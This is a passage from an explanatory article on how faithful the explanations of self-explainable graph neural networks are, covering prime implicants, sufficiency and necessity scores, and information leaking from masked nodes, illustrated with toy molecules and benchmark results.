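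Finally, the theorem assumes perfect accuracy, but the models that Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues tested on MUTAG were right about 79% of the time. The result also covers only penalties on size or information, so it leaves out DIR, which uses a fixed ratio. The researchers expect it to extend to many after-the-fact explainers, such as GNNExplainer, because they have a similar objective.

### Prime implicant explanations

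A minimal explanation gives the right answer when the model receives it alone. We might want something stronger, namely a subgraph that settles the answer no matter how much of the rest of the graph is present. This is a prime implicant explanation, an idea from logic that researchers had mostly applied to tables and images. R is a prime implicant explanation of f(G) if

1. R is part of G, or all of it,
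2. f(R′) = f(G) for every R′ that contains R and lies within G, and
3. no smaller part of R meets condition 2.

Condition 3 compares R only with its own parts, so a graph can have prime implicants of different sizes. The complete set of prime implicants of a propositional formula is enough to reconstruct it.

With the stronger condition, the explanation reveals the odd rule used by the carbon-counting model from the first section. 1-nitrobutane has four carbons, one more than the model's limit, so the model highlights two of them and outputs "negative". Those two carbons are not a prime implicant, because adding the nitro group and one more carbon gives a fragment that the model labels "positive". The only prime implicant is the full set of four carbons.

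For 1-nitropropane, however, the same model's prime implicant is the nitro group. The molecule has only three carbons, so adding atoms from the rest of it to the nitro group can't change the answer. Prime implicants cover only what is in the graph being explained, so a user who looked only at small molecules would never learn that a fourth carbon can change the answer.

### Two rules on a triangle

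Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues compare the two kinds of explanation on a triangle, with three nodes and an edge between each pair. Consider two models, each of which follows one rule perfectly:

- the some-edge rule: positive if the graph has at least one edge, or ∃x∃y E(x, y) in logical notation;
- the every-node rule: positive if every node has an edge, or ∀x∃y E(x, y).

Both models label the triangle "positive". Now keep a single edge and the two nodes at its ends. An edge exists, so the some-edge model outputs "positive". Both remaining nodes have an edge, so the every-node model does too. A lone node gets "negative" from both, so nothing smaller works. (This leaves out the empty graph, which has no node without an edge and so technically satisfies the every-node rule.)

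The two rules have different prime implicants. Under the some-edge rule, one edge guarantees the same answer no matter which other nodes and edges are restored. The every-node rule requires two edges, which together touch all three nodes. One edge is not enough because restoring the third node without its edges leaves it isolated and changes the answer to "negative".

| | Some-edge rule | Every-node rule |
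|---|---|---|
| Minimal explanations of the triangle | any one edge | any one edge |
| Prime implicants of the triangle | any one edge | any two edges |

The two models have the same minimal explanations on every graph where their predictions agree, not just on the triangles in the first row. When both output "positive", each edge is a minimal explanation for both. Both output "negative" only if the graph has no edges, and then each single node is a minimal explanation for both. Collecting explanations from thousands of these graphs therefore wouldn't help a user tell the models apart. The user can do that only by finding a graph on which the predictions differ, such as one with an edge and an isolated node.

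An explanation of a single prediction doesn't have to reveal the whole rule, and Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues ask for much less. They want the explanations of two different models to differ on at least one graph where the models predict the same label. Minimal explanations can fail even this test, while the prime implicants of these two models differ on the triangle. Minimal explanations also add no information that prime implicants lack, since each one is a prime implicant of some graph, namely itself. For example, a single edge is a prime implicant under the every-node rule if the graph consists of just that edge.

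The triangle example depends on restoring a node without its edges, which a node mask can't do because it keeps every edge between the nodes it keeps. With a node mask, restoring the third node of a triangle also restores both of its edges, so two joined nodes are a prime implicant under either rule. But the two rules still give different results for node masks on a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4. Each joined pair is a minimal explanation under both rules, and a prime implicant under the some-edge rule. Under the every-node rule, the only prime implicant is the middle pair, 2 and 3. The pair 1 and 2 fails because node 4 could be restored without node 3.

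### The isolated node

In a graph of three nodes where u₁ and u₂ share an edge and u₃ has none, the model using the every-node rule outputs "negative" because u₃ has no edge. But the subgraph containing only u₁ or only u₂ also gets "negative", because each node loses its only edge when the other is removed. All three nodes are therefore minimal explanations, and an extractor that always highlights u₁ has the same loss as one that highlights u₃.

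The mask itself produces the evidence, because the answer depends on a missing edge and dropping a node removes its edges. Prime implicants avoid this problem because they must give the same answer whichever dropped nodes are restored. Restoring u₂ and its edge to u₁ changes the answer to "positive", so neither u₁ nor u₂ qualifies. Only u₃ stays isolated whichever nodes are restored, so it is the only prime implicant.

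### Labels that depend on a motif

This problem doesn't arise for many of the tasks researchers care about. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that if a rule only requires certain nodes to exist, with certain features and edges among them, then every minimal explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. The nitro rule has this form because it only requires a nitrogen bonded to two different oxygens.

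To see why, take a smallest subgraph that gets the answer "positive". It must contain nodes that fill the roles of x, y and z. Restoring other parts of the molecule leaves those atoms and bonds in place, so the answer is still "positive". No smaller part of the subgraph gets this answer, since the subgraph would then not be the smallest. So if a model meets the theorem's assumptions and highlights three atoms of 1-nitropropane, the user knows any part of the molecule that includes those atoms gets the same answer.

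The result can fail for rules that contain a "not" if a subgraph can drop an edge while keeping both of its ends. Suppose the rule is "some two nodes have no edge between them" and the graph is the chain 1–2–3. Nodes 1 and 2 without their edge are then a minimal explanation, but restoring the edge changes the answer to "negative". Node masks avoid this problem because the retained subgraph includes every edge between its nodes.

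The theorem also covers only positive predictions. If a molecule has no nitro group, any single atom is a minimal explanation of "negative". It is also a prime implicant, since no part of the molecule contains a nitro group. But highlighting a carbon doesn't explain why the molecule is considered safe, because the absence of a nitro group isn't located at any particular atom.

Still, this theorem is the best available theoretical support for masks of this kind. Chemists already use lists of structural alerts, which are motifs associated with toxicity, and much work on explaining GNNs assumes that a motif determines the label. But the theorem supports only the target of training, which a trained model may miss. On GOODMotif, a synthetic task where the label depends on which of three motifs a graph contains, SMGNN was 93% accurate, but its explanations were no more faithful than the same scores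 in shuffled order, by a measure explained in the next section.

### Ties, size and cost

A molecule can have more than one equally good minimal explanation. If it has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, highlighting both would double the penalty, so the model with the lowest loss highlights only one. The loss does not determine which, so two training runs could highlight different groups and both be optimal. This ambiguity is separate from the redundancy that Tai and colleagues describe, and stronger penalties would not remove it.

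Prime implicants aren't unique either, and some rules have a great many of them. In a RedBlueNodes graph with 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, the correct answer is "positive". A minimal explanation is a single red node, which doesn't show that the rule compares red with blue. A prime implicant has to keep the answer "positive" even if all 20 blue nodes are added back and no other red ones are, so it consists of 20 red nodes. There are about 30 million ways to choose 20 red nodes out of 30, and each is a prime implicant, but none conveys the rule as well as the words "at least as many red as blue".

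An explanation's size can be a problem even when the rule is short. Under the every-node rule, a prime implicant is a set of edges that touches every node but would miss at least one if any edge were removed. Each edge touches two nodes, so the explanation for a graph of 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges, and it grows with the graph while the rule stays the same.

Prime implicants are also harder to find. Without knowledge of the model's rule, checking a candidate means running the model on every subgraph that contains it. A three-atom candidate takes 8 runs in 1-nitropropane, but 2²⁷, or about 134 million, in a thirty-atom molecule. Checking that three atoms are a minimal explanation in the larger molecule takes fewer than 500 runs, because only single atoms and pairs are smaller. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues conclude that training a GNN to output prime implicants for every task would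 be a mistake, even though prime implicants are more informative.

### A second channel for simple rules

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues tell lay readers that explanations may leave out some of the reasons for a prediction, or be identical when the reasons differ. They propose a Dual-Channel GNN so that a subgraph doesn't have to express everything. One channel is an ordinary self-explainable GNN, and the other is a simple, readable model. In their experiments, the second channel is a linear model that adds up the feature vectors of all the nodes, ignores the edges, and multiplies the total by a small set of weights. A small network combines the two channels' outputs and learns how much weight to give each. The channels train separately for 20 passes through the data, then together.

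They tested the design on RedBlueNodes, GOODMotif and a third synthetic task, TopoFeature, where a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. The accuracies for the version built on SMGNN, in percent, include what happened when they switched off one channel of the trained model:

| Task | SMGNN alone | Both channels | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
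| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

Chance is 50% for the first two tasks and about 33% for GOODMotif. The model used the rule channel to count colours, the subgraph channel to find motifs, and both for TopoFeature, as the tasks require. The learned rules were also readable. On RedBlueNodes, the linear model gave red and blue equal and opposite weights, which is equivalent to the true rule. On TopoFeature, its threshold averaged 1.23 red nodes, which means "at least two" because node counts are whole numbers.

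On five real datasets the gains were small. The second channel raised the F1 score from 97 to 99 on AIDS, a set of compounds tested against HIV, and raised accuracy by one or two points on a sentiment dataset. It changed scores on MUTAG by at most one point, and lowered them by one point on a dataset about the blood–brain barrier. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

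In the AIDS dataset, the number of atoms in a compound almost determines the label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature equal to 1, so that the linear model could count atoms, and pushed much harder for sparse models. The ordinary self-explainable GNNs dropped to F1 scores of 68 to 70. The dual-channel versions reached 99 in the runs that used the rule channel (at least eight out of ten), learning roughly the rule "at most 13 atoms". A retained subgraph can't express that rule. When a compound has at most 13 atoms, its minimal explanation is a single atom, because one atom also satisfies the rule.

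Results were less consistent on unfamiliar graphs. When TopoFeature graphs grew to 250 nodes, SMGNN's accuracy was 55% alone and 93% with the second channel. On the two altered versions of GOODMotif, accuracy with the second channel was higher in one case (82%, compared with 65% without it) and lower in the other (43%, compared with 62%). Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues attribute the drop to the general instability of models not specially trained for such shifts.

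They also report smaller explanations, but support this only with histograms of scores and drawings of example graphs. On TopoFeature, SMGNN alone gave high scores to the edges of the cycle but failed to highlight the red nodes, although the label depends on them. This is a little surprising, because "a cycle of a given shape and two red nodes" is a rule about what exists, so the motif theorem covers it. With the second channel handling the red nodes, fewer edges had high scores, and the highlighted part was closer to the cycle alone. The drawings use thresholds of 0.8 for SMGNN and 0.2 for the dual-channel version, chosen by looking at the histograms. In the run shown, the dual-channel model's non-zero scores clustered around 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 would have returned almost nothing.

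The linear channel helps with rules about counts but not with the every-node rule. The sum of the node features is the same whether or not one of the nodes is isolated, so a dual-channel model would have to handle that rule with the subgraph channel, where one edge is still a minimal explanation. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues leave more expressive second channels to future work and suggest extracting logical rules as one option.

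## Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A minimal explanation only has to yield the same prediction when the model receives it alone. Faithfulness concerns which changes to the original graph would change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They found no consistent formal definition in research on language-processing models, where researchers devised different tests in different papers. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues fitted the existing tests for GNNs into one definition based on sufficiency and necessity.

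### The strict definitions

In the strict version from the first section, R is sufficient if no change to C changes the output, and necessary if every change to R changes the output. R is strictly faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary.

Suppose the test allows only deletions and the output is the label. For the nitro-finding model and 1-nitropropane, the nitro group is then strictly faithful, because deleting carbons never changes the "positive" label and deleting any atom of the group always does. Wrongly including or omitting a single atom means R is no longer strictly faithful. If R also includes carbon 3, deleting that carbon alone doesn't change the label, so R is not strictly necessary. If R leaves out an oxygen, deleting that oxygen changes the label, so R is not strictly sufficient.

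### Degrees of faithfulness

Practical scores replace "no change" and "every change" with averages. Let D(C) be the average change in the output over a sample of permitted changes to C, and D(R) the same for changes to R. Then

sufficiency = exp(−D(C))

necessity = 1 − exp(−D(R))

faithfulness = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity).

The last line is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which stays close to the lower of the two. With a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.2, faithfulness is 0.36 / 1.1, or about 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. Raising sufficiency to 1 barely changes the result, but raising necessity to 0.3 instead brings it to 0.45. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes an earlier "characterization score" by Amara and colleagues, a weighted harmonic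 mean modelled on the score that combines a search engine's precision and recall.

The size of a change in the output can be measured in several ways. The strictest measures compare the probabilities of all the classes. A looser one compares only the probability of the predicted class, so it misses a shift in probability between two other classes. The loosest is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

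With the label-only measure, the scores don't cover the full range from 0 to 1. If every change to R flips the label, D(R) is 1. Necessity is then 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, by the formula of Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, who use this measure, though they write that it is 1. The highest possible faithfulness is 0.77. Sufficiency can't fall below 0.37, so faithfulness is zero only when necessity is zero.

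### Which changes count

The carbon-counting model from the first section keeps the nitro group of 1-nitropropane, but would change its answer if the chain had a fourth carbon. This explanation gets the maximum score of 0.77 on a test that only deletes single atoms, because no deletion can produce a longer chain. If the changes to C are an even mix of deleting a carbon and adding one to the chain, half of them flip the label. With the same model and highlighted atoms, sufficiency then drops to 0.61 and faithfulness to 0.62.

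Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that this gap can be as large as the measure of change allows if some graph containing R gets a very different output. They conclude that a bank certifying its own explanations must disclose the details of the test.

They cite Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, for the view that sufficiency means little without such context. In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the bank explains that this income and deposit are sufficient, and the applicant then spends 20,000 of the savings, the bank will refuse the loan. The explanation was correct only as long as the applicant didn't spend the savings. By contrast, savings of 45,001 are enough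 whatever the income. Beckers doesn't insist on explanations this strong, but argues that an explanation should name the variables that must be left alone.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, define faithfulness without dividing the graph into R and C. They treat the explanation as a simpler function p that stands in for the model f, and measure the average of

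[(p(G) − p(G′)) − (f(G) − f(G′))]²,

where G′ is a slightly altered copy of G. An explanation is faithful if its output moves by the same amount as the model's. For a mask, p is the model applied to the masked graph. GNNExplainer's masks can do badly on this measure, partly because the method pushes the probability of the predicted label as high as possible, whatever it was on the original graph.

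### Larger subgraphs

A strictly sufficient R stays sufficient when atoms are added to it, because fewer atoms are left in C to change. Strict necessity requires the label to change when any atom in R is removed, so adding atoms can make R lose strict necessity but never gain it. The averaged scores usually follow the same pattern. The table compares four possible explanations of the nitro-finding model's prediction for 1-nitropropane. Each test deletes one atom at random, from C for sufficiency and from R for necessity, and counts how often the label changes.

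| Atoms in R | Label changes, C | Label changes, R | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and one oxygen | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Nitro group | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Nitro group and carbon 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Whole molecule | nothing to delete | 3 of 6 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Without necessity, the last three rows would tie, and a mask that keeps everything would count as a perfect explanation. The differences are fairly small, though, and the whole molecule still gets 0.56 out of a possible 0.77 despite explaining nothing. Some ways of changing R don't penalise extra atoms at all, a defect that a later section covers.

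### When several parts would each be enough

Under the some-edge rule from the previous section, suppose a mask keeps one edge of a graph that has several. Changes to the other edges can't affect the answer, so sufficiency is 1. Deleting the kept edge leaves the others in place, so the answer is still "positive" and necessity is 0. Their harmonic mean is therefore also 0. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues use this case to prove that a minimal explanation can have zero faithfulness, even though minimal explanations for this rule are also prime implicants.

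Adding edges to R doesn't raise the score until R has all of them, and even then the score is low. There are seven ways to delete one or more of a triangle's three edges, and only deleting all three changes the answer. If the seven are equally likely, necessity is 0.13 and faithfulness is 0.23. Here necessity rises when R grows to include every edge, whereas it usually falls as R grows.

In general, necessity is above zero only if R overlaps with every prime implicant of the prediction, because a prime implicant that lies entirely in C preserves the answer when R is deleted. In the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, one whole group has zero necessity because the other group preserves the answer. One oxygen from each group has some necessity because deleting both changes the answer, but those two atoms alone would never produce the answer "positive".

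Someone who wants to change the outcome can reasonably demand necessity and fault the one-edge explanation for lacking it. If a chemist removes the highlighted nitro group from the molecule that has two, the model still predicts "positive". An auditor has a similar problem if a lending model can reject an applicant on either of two improper grounds and the explanation mentions only one. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues say that a faithful explanation should highlight all possible causes of a prediction, and one edge clearly doesn't.

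Beckers gives reasons for the opposite answer. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. Either alone is enough for approval, so the bank would approve the loan whatever the income. The income's necessity would be zero, yet it is a good explanation, and the applicant learns from it that they could spend their savings and still qualify. Beckers calls an income of 250,000, rather than 200,000, an *actual cause* of the approval because it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation in which 200,000 could not replace it. The same reasoning works for the edge, whose presence guarantees "positive" while its absence doesn't.

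A sufficient explanation can include parts that are not causes in this sense. Beckers describes a fire that sets off the sprinklers, which then put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down. But having no fire would guarantee the same result whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival. Such cases arise only when one variable affects another. Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, as when a test can delete each edge separately, every part of a minimal sufficient explanation is an actual cause.

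Another objection to the demand concerns an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but don't endorse. Tests that erase the supposedly important part of an input, and require the decision to change, rely on different parts contributing independently. This assumption is false here because the effect of deleting one edge depends on whether any others remain.

The kept edge is enough to produce the prediction, but it doesn't show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Highlighting an edge doesn't indicate whether it is sufficient or necessary. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement for a related reason, because an explanation should match both the causes of the model's decision and what people will take the explanation to mean about the model's behaviour.

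Evaluations should at least report sufficiency and necessity separately alongside the combined score. If the mask kept an isolated node instead of an edge, faithfulness would also be zero, although that node has nothing to do with the prediction.

The zero necessity also depends on keeping C intact while R changes. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) defines necessity over subgraphs that lack some or all of R, and these may also lack parts of C. If a triangle keeps all its nodes, there are four sets of edges without the kept edge, and the model predicts "negative" only for the empty set. If the four sets are equally likely, the prediction changes a quarter of the time, so the one-edge explanation has nonzero necessity.

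### When only the whole graph is strictly faithful

Strict faithfulness leads to a different problem in ordinary GNNs, which have no extractor. A GNN is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Designers want this property because a GNN needs it to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove the following for an injective GNN with two classes and L rounds of message passing:

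- for a prediction about a graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph;
- for a prediction about a node, it is everything within L steps of that node, provided that nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours.

The result covers changes that add nothing to the graph, and it counts any shift in the predicted probabilities as a change in output. Suppose an explanation of 1-nitropropane leaves out carbon 1. That carbon belongs to C, so the test can delete it. Because the network is injective, the probability of "positive" must change, perhaps only from 0.950 to 0.949, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The same argument applies to everything else whose messages reach the prediction, so R must include all of it. C then has no effect on the output, and every change to R affects it. R can't include anything more, because a node more than L steps from the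 target could change without affecting the output, which would break strict necessity.

This argument does not depend on the learned weights. With two rounds of message passing, the explanation for a prediction about the carbon farthest from the nitro group is always the chain of three carbons, whether the network learned to detect nitro groups or something else. This explanation is perfectly faithful but gives the user no information about what the model learned.

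If the test counts only changes of label, the result no longer holds, and a smaller explanation can be strictly faithful, like the nitro group earlier in this section. If the test allows additions, there may be no strictly faithful explanation. For example, the nitro-finding model labels propane "negative", but adding a nitro group changes the label, whichever carbons the explanation keeps.

Graded scores handle the problem better. Suppose deleting a carbon lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.950 to 0.949, and deleting any atom of the nitro group lowers it to 0.05. When faithfulness is computed from these probabilities, with one atom deleted at a time, the nitro group scores 0.74 and the whole molecule 0.53, although only the whole molecule is strictly faithful. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to judge faithfulness by degree. They call strictly faithful interpretation a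 "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information.

### How two-part models can escape

A self-explainable GNN can avoid the whole-graph result because the model as a whole need not be injective. The extractor discards C, so all graphs from which it selects the same R can get the same output. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues argue that strict faithfulness is then possible with an R smaller than the graph, if

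- the extractor selects the same R after every permitted change to C,
- everything outside R has a score of exactly zero,
- the classifier starts from the original node features, not from vectors the extractor has computed,
- the readout combines only the nodes in R,
- the classifier is injective.

The first four conditions prevent C from affecting the output, either directly or through the extractor, so R is strictly sufficient. Injectivity is meant to make R strictly necessary, because a different fragment then produces a different output.

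That last step also requires that, once the kept subgraph is deleted, the extractor has no identical one to keep instead, which is the redundancy problem again. Suppose the extractor always keeps the first edge in the graph's list of edges. Deleting other edges doesn't change which edge it keeps, so it meets the stability condition. But if the test deletes the kept edge, the extractor keeps the next one. When all the nodes have the same features, the classifier then receives an identical fragment and gives an identical output, even if it is injective.

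Azzolin, Longa and colleagues present their argument as a conceptual blueprint more than a design, and cite doubts about whether training can produce a truly injective GNN. Existing models also fall well short of the conditions. According to Azzolin and Longa's summary of work by Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, the classifiers in popular self-explainable GNNs seem to be more faithful to random subgraphs than to the models' own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it, and that the same tests should apply to such models as to after-the-fact methods.

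### Faithfulness and accuracy

Accuracy compares a prediction with the correct label, while faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. A prediction can be correct while its explanation is unfaithful, or the reverse. For example, a third invented model outputs "positive" for any molecule with a nitrogen and keeps that nitrogen as its explanation. Propylamine has three carbons and a nitrogen but no nitro group, so its correct label is "negative". The model gets this label wrong, but its explanation is faithful. The tests of faithfulness here can delete atoms or lengthen the carbon chain.

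| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | The nitro-finding model labels 1-nitropropane "positive" and keeps the nitro group. | The carbon-counting model gives the same label and keeps the same atoms, but a fourth carbon would change its answer. |
| Wrong label | The nitrogen-finding model labels propylamine "positive" and keeps the nitrogen. | The carbon-counting model labels 1-nitrobutane "negative" and keeps two carbons, but deleting either of the others would change its answer. |

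The faithful explanation of a wrong answer is probably the most useful of the four to a developer, because it shows that the model responds to nitrogen instead of nitro groups. An evaluation that rewarded explanations for highlighting the correct evidence would give it a low score. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human-provided correct answers.

Trained models can also be accurate without having faithful explanations. On Motif-Size, a synthetic task in which a motif determines the label, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92% for GISST and 74% for RAGE, another self-explainable GNN. On a scale from 0 to 100, GISST's faithfulness was only 50, compared with 63 for RAGE, although RAGE's results varied a lot between runs. On BaMS, another synthetic task, GSAT and GISST were both 100% accurate, with faithfulness scores of 35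 and 25. Each faithfulness score is the best from three explanation sizes, so a poorly chosen size doesn't explain the low scores.

Greater faithfulness can reduce accuracy. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues saw this in two cases when they modified models to rely more on the models' explanations. They consider it natural, because a classifier that can use only R will do badly if R misses the relevant part of the graph. An accurate model doesn't necessarily get its information from the content of the nodes it highlights. For example, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained models to highlight a green or violet node that appears in every graph, while comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes with at least 99% accuracy.

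## How dropped nodes still influence the prediction

Reading a mask as an explanation assumes that the classifier receives only R. For most published models this is only roughly true. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues describe four ways in which information from dropped nodes can still reach the classifier, and they tried to block them in several existing models, with mixed results.

### Following one dropped atom

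In 1-nitropropane, for example, a threshold of 0.5 drops carbon 3 because its score is 0.30. If the classifier received only the nitro group and ran two rounds of the bare message passing from the first section, the nitrogen's vector would go from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2) and then to (0, 3, 4). The first entry, for carbon, should stay at 0.

If the model predicts with soft scores, carbon 3 still influences all three highlighted atoms, even though the user's picture shows it as dropped. The bond between carbon 3 and the nitrogen has a weight of 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, and each nitrogen–oxygen bond has a weight of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. In the first round, the nitrogen receives 0.285 of carbon 3's vector. In the second, it passes 0.24 on to each oxygen and receives another 0.285 from carbon 3, which brings its total to 0.57.

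The classifier trains on these weakened signals, so it can learn large weights that restore them. Because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, training can reduce this leak but not eliminate it. GSAT's penalty pushes the scores of irrelevant parts of the graph towards r instead of 0, and at r = 0.7 the bond from carbon 3 to the nitrogen would have a weight of 0.67.

A hard mask removes the bond, but carbon 3 can still influence the prediction if the classifier starts from vectors that the extractor computed. Carbon 3 contributes two of the three units of carbon in the nitrogen's two-round vector, (3, 4, 4), and carbon 2 contributes the other. So although the classifier receives only three atoms, it could distinguish nitromethane, which has one carbon, from any longer chain. If the extractor ran four rounds, the classifier could distinguish a chain of three carbons from a chain of four. It could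 then behave exactly like the carbon-counting model, even if the extractor always selected the nitro group.

The remedy is to give the classifier the original node features, as GISST, GSAT and RAGE already do. However, these features can also contain information about dropped nodes. For example, a feature that records whether an atom is in a ring keeps its value after the mask drops half the ring. In the synthetic datasets that Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues used, each node's features include the number of edges and triangles it belongs to. In SST2, a dataset of sentences converted to graphs, each word's features come from a language model that has already mixed in information from the rest of the sentence.

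Dropped atoms can also influence the prediction through the readout, as with L2XGNN's edge masks. Even with a hard mask and original features, a sum over all six atoms gives (3, 7, 10) instead of (0, 7, 10). To reduce this influence, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues multiply each node's vector by its score before the readout. Their models mask edges, so a node's score is the average of its edges' scores. With soft scores, this reduces the dropped nodes' contribution but doesn't remove it.

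Nodes with scores of exactly 0 can still affect the prediction if the readout takes a mean over all the nodes, as it did for RAGE in these experiments. The readout then divides (0, 7, 10) by six for 1-nitropropane and by seven for 1-nitrobutane, so the classifier's input still encodes how many atoms the mask dropped.

Finally, some GNNs add a virtual node that exchanges messages with every other node, so that information can cross a large graph quickly. Suppose the virtual node starts at (0, 0, 0). In the first round it collects (3, 1, 2) from the six atoms, and in the second it sends that vector to all of them. The nitrogen ends up with (3, 4, 6), whatever the mask does to the bonds. Carbon 1 contributes as much as carbon 3, even though it is three bonds from the nitrogen and the classifier runs only two rounds. Removing the virtual node prevents this, but information then crosses the graph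 more slowly.

### Explanations compared with random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues found signs of the problem in 2023, two years before Azzolin, Longa and colleagues published their list of leaks. They reran trained self-explainable GNNs on the explanation alone and on the complement alone, and repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size. If an explanation is good, replacing the full graph with only the explanation should rarely change whether the model's prediction is correct, while replacing it with only the complement should often do so.

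GISST was the only one of the four models that learns a mask. It was 87% accurate on BBBP, a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. When GISST was given only its own explanation, its prediction switched between right and wrong for 29% of compounds, compared with 21% for a random subgraph. When it was given only the rest of the compound, its prediction switched for 16%, compared with 20% when the mask was random. The explanation therefore did worse than a random subgraph on both tests, and on a third that compared predicted probabilities.

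GISST's explanations did much better than random subgraphs on BA-2Motifs, where keeping only the explanation changed 14% of predictions and keeping only a random subgraph changed 32%. They also did somewhat better on MUTAG and BaMS, but by less than the variation between runs. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues wrote in a later summary that popular models seem more faithful to random subgraphs, but this is true of GISST on only one of the four datasets, and even there the results varied a lot between runs.

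The other three models explain predictions through prototypes, which are learned examples that they compare with the input. One of them, PIGNN+P, was perfectly accurate on BA-2Motifs, but removing the subgraph it gave as an explanation changed only 1% of its predictions, while removing a random subgraph changed 50%. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues suggested that such models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate a prototype into nodes and edges. This can't explain GISST's results on BBBP, and they left the causes in other kinds of models to later work.

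### What happened when researchers closed the leaks

To study that question, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues added the missing safeguards to existing models and retrained them. They tested GISST, GSAT and RAGE in one set of experiments. In another, they tested GSAT and two models designed for unfamiliar graphs, CIGA and LECI, on graphs that differed systematically from the training data. Each result is an average over five runs.

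The sufficiency test deleted edges from the complement (the part of the graph outside the kept subgraph) or replaced it with the complement of another graph. The replacement was made in the input graph because swapping vectors the network had already computed would have left leaked information in the test.

The table gives accuracy and then faithfulness, both out of 100, for GSAT and RAGE. Motif2 is a synthetic task like Motif-Size. "Weighted readout" means multiplying the node vectors by their scores before the readout.

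| Model and repair | BaMS | Motif2 | Motif-Size | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, unchanged | 100 / 35 | 92 / 61 | 90 / 60 | 79 / 27 |
| GSAT, weighted readout | 100 / 35 | 92 / 63 | 90 / 65 | 80 / 33 |
| GSAT, hard scores | 98 / 21 | 53 / 24 | 54 / 22 | 71 / 31 |
| RAGE, unchanged | 96 / 33 | 83 / 64 | 74 / 63 | 82 / 33 |
| RAGE, weighted readout | 96 / 33 | 85 / 66 | 71 / 55 | 84 / 33 |
| RAGE, hard scores | 97 / 46 | 85 / 65 | 78 / 65 | 84 / 46 |

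The weighted readout was the most dependable fix. Across both sets of tests, it raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, made no difference in four and lowered it in one. Several of the gains were only one or two points, which is within the variation between runs. The largest gain was for CIGA on Motif2, where faithfulness rose from 38 to 54 and accuracy was almost unchanged at a poor 45%. For GSAT on the unfamiliar Motif2 graphs, however, faithfulness rose only from 58 to 60, while accuracy fell from 75% to 59%.

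Those 15 cases leave out SST2 and a large molecular dataset called LBAPcore. On these two datasets, the weighted readout lowered faithfulness in four of six cases. GSAT and LECI had given nearly every edge in them the same score, and an ordinary GNN with no mask was about as accurate as they were. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues doubt that such datasets are suitable for testing this kind of explanation. If the label depends on the whole graph, a model that relies more on a small part of it will probably get worse.

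The best results came from LECI on images of coloured handwritten digits, converted to graphs. The test digits had colours absent from the training data, and the unchanged model was only 26% accurate. Closing the leaks made the model much more accurate in this case. The weighted readout raised accuracy to 58%, and adding hard scores and removing the virtual node raised it to 75%. Faithfulness rose from 48 to 61.

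Using the original features had less consistent effects. Only CIGA needed this fix, and its faithfulness rose from 38 to 49 on Motif2 and from 36 to 49 on the digits. But its accuracy on the digits fell from 23% to 13%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Removing the virtual node raised faithfulness on the digits for LECI and CIGA and slightly lowered it for GSAT.

### Why exact zeros are hard to train

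Hard scores should be the most thorough fix, and they improved RAGE's faithfulness on every dataset in the table, from 33 to 46 on both BaMS and BBBP but only slightly on the other two. But with hard scores, GSAT's accuracy fell from 92% to 53% on Motif2 and from 90% to 54% on Motif-Size. Its accuracy on the training data was also only about 50%, so it was failing to learn rather than overfitting.

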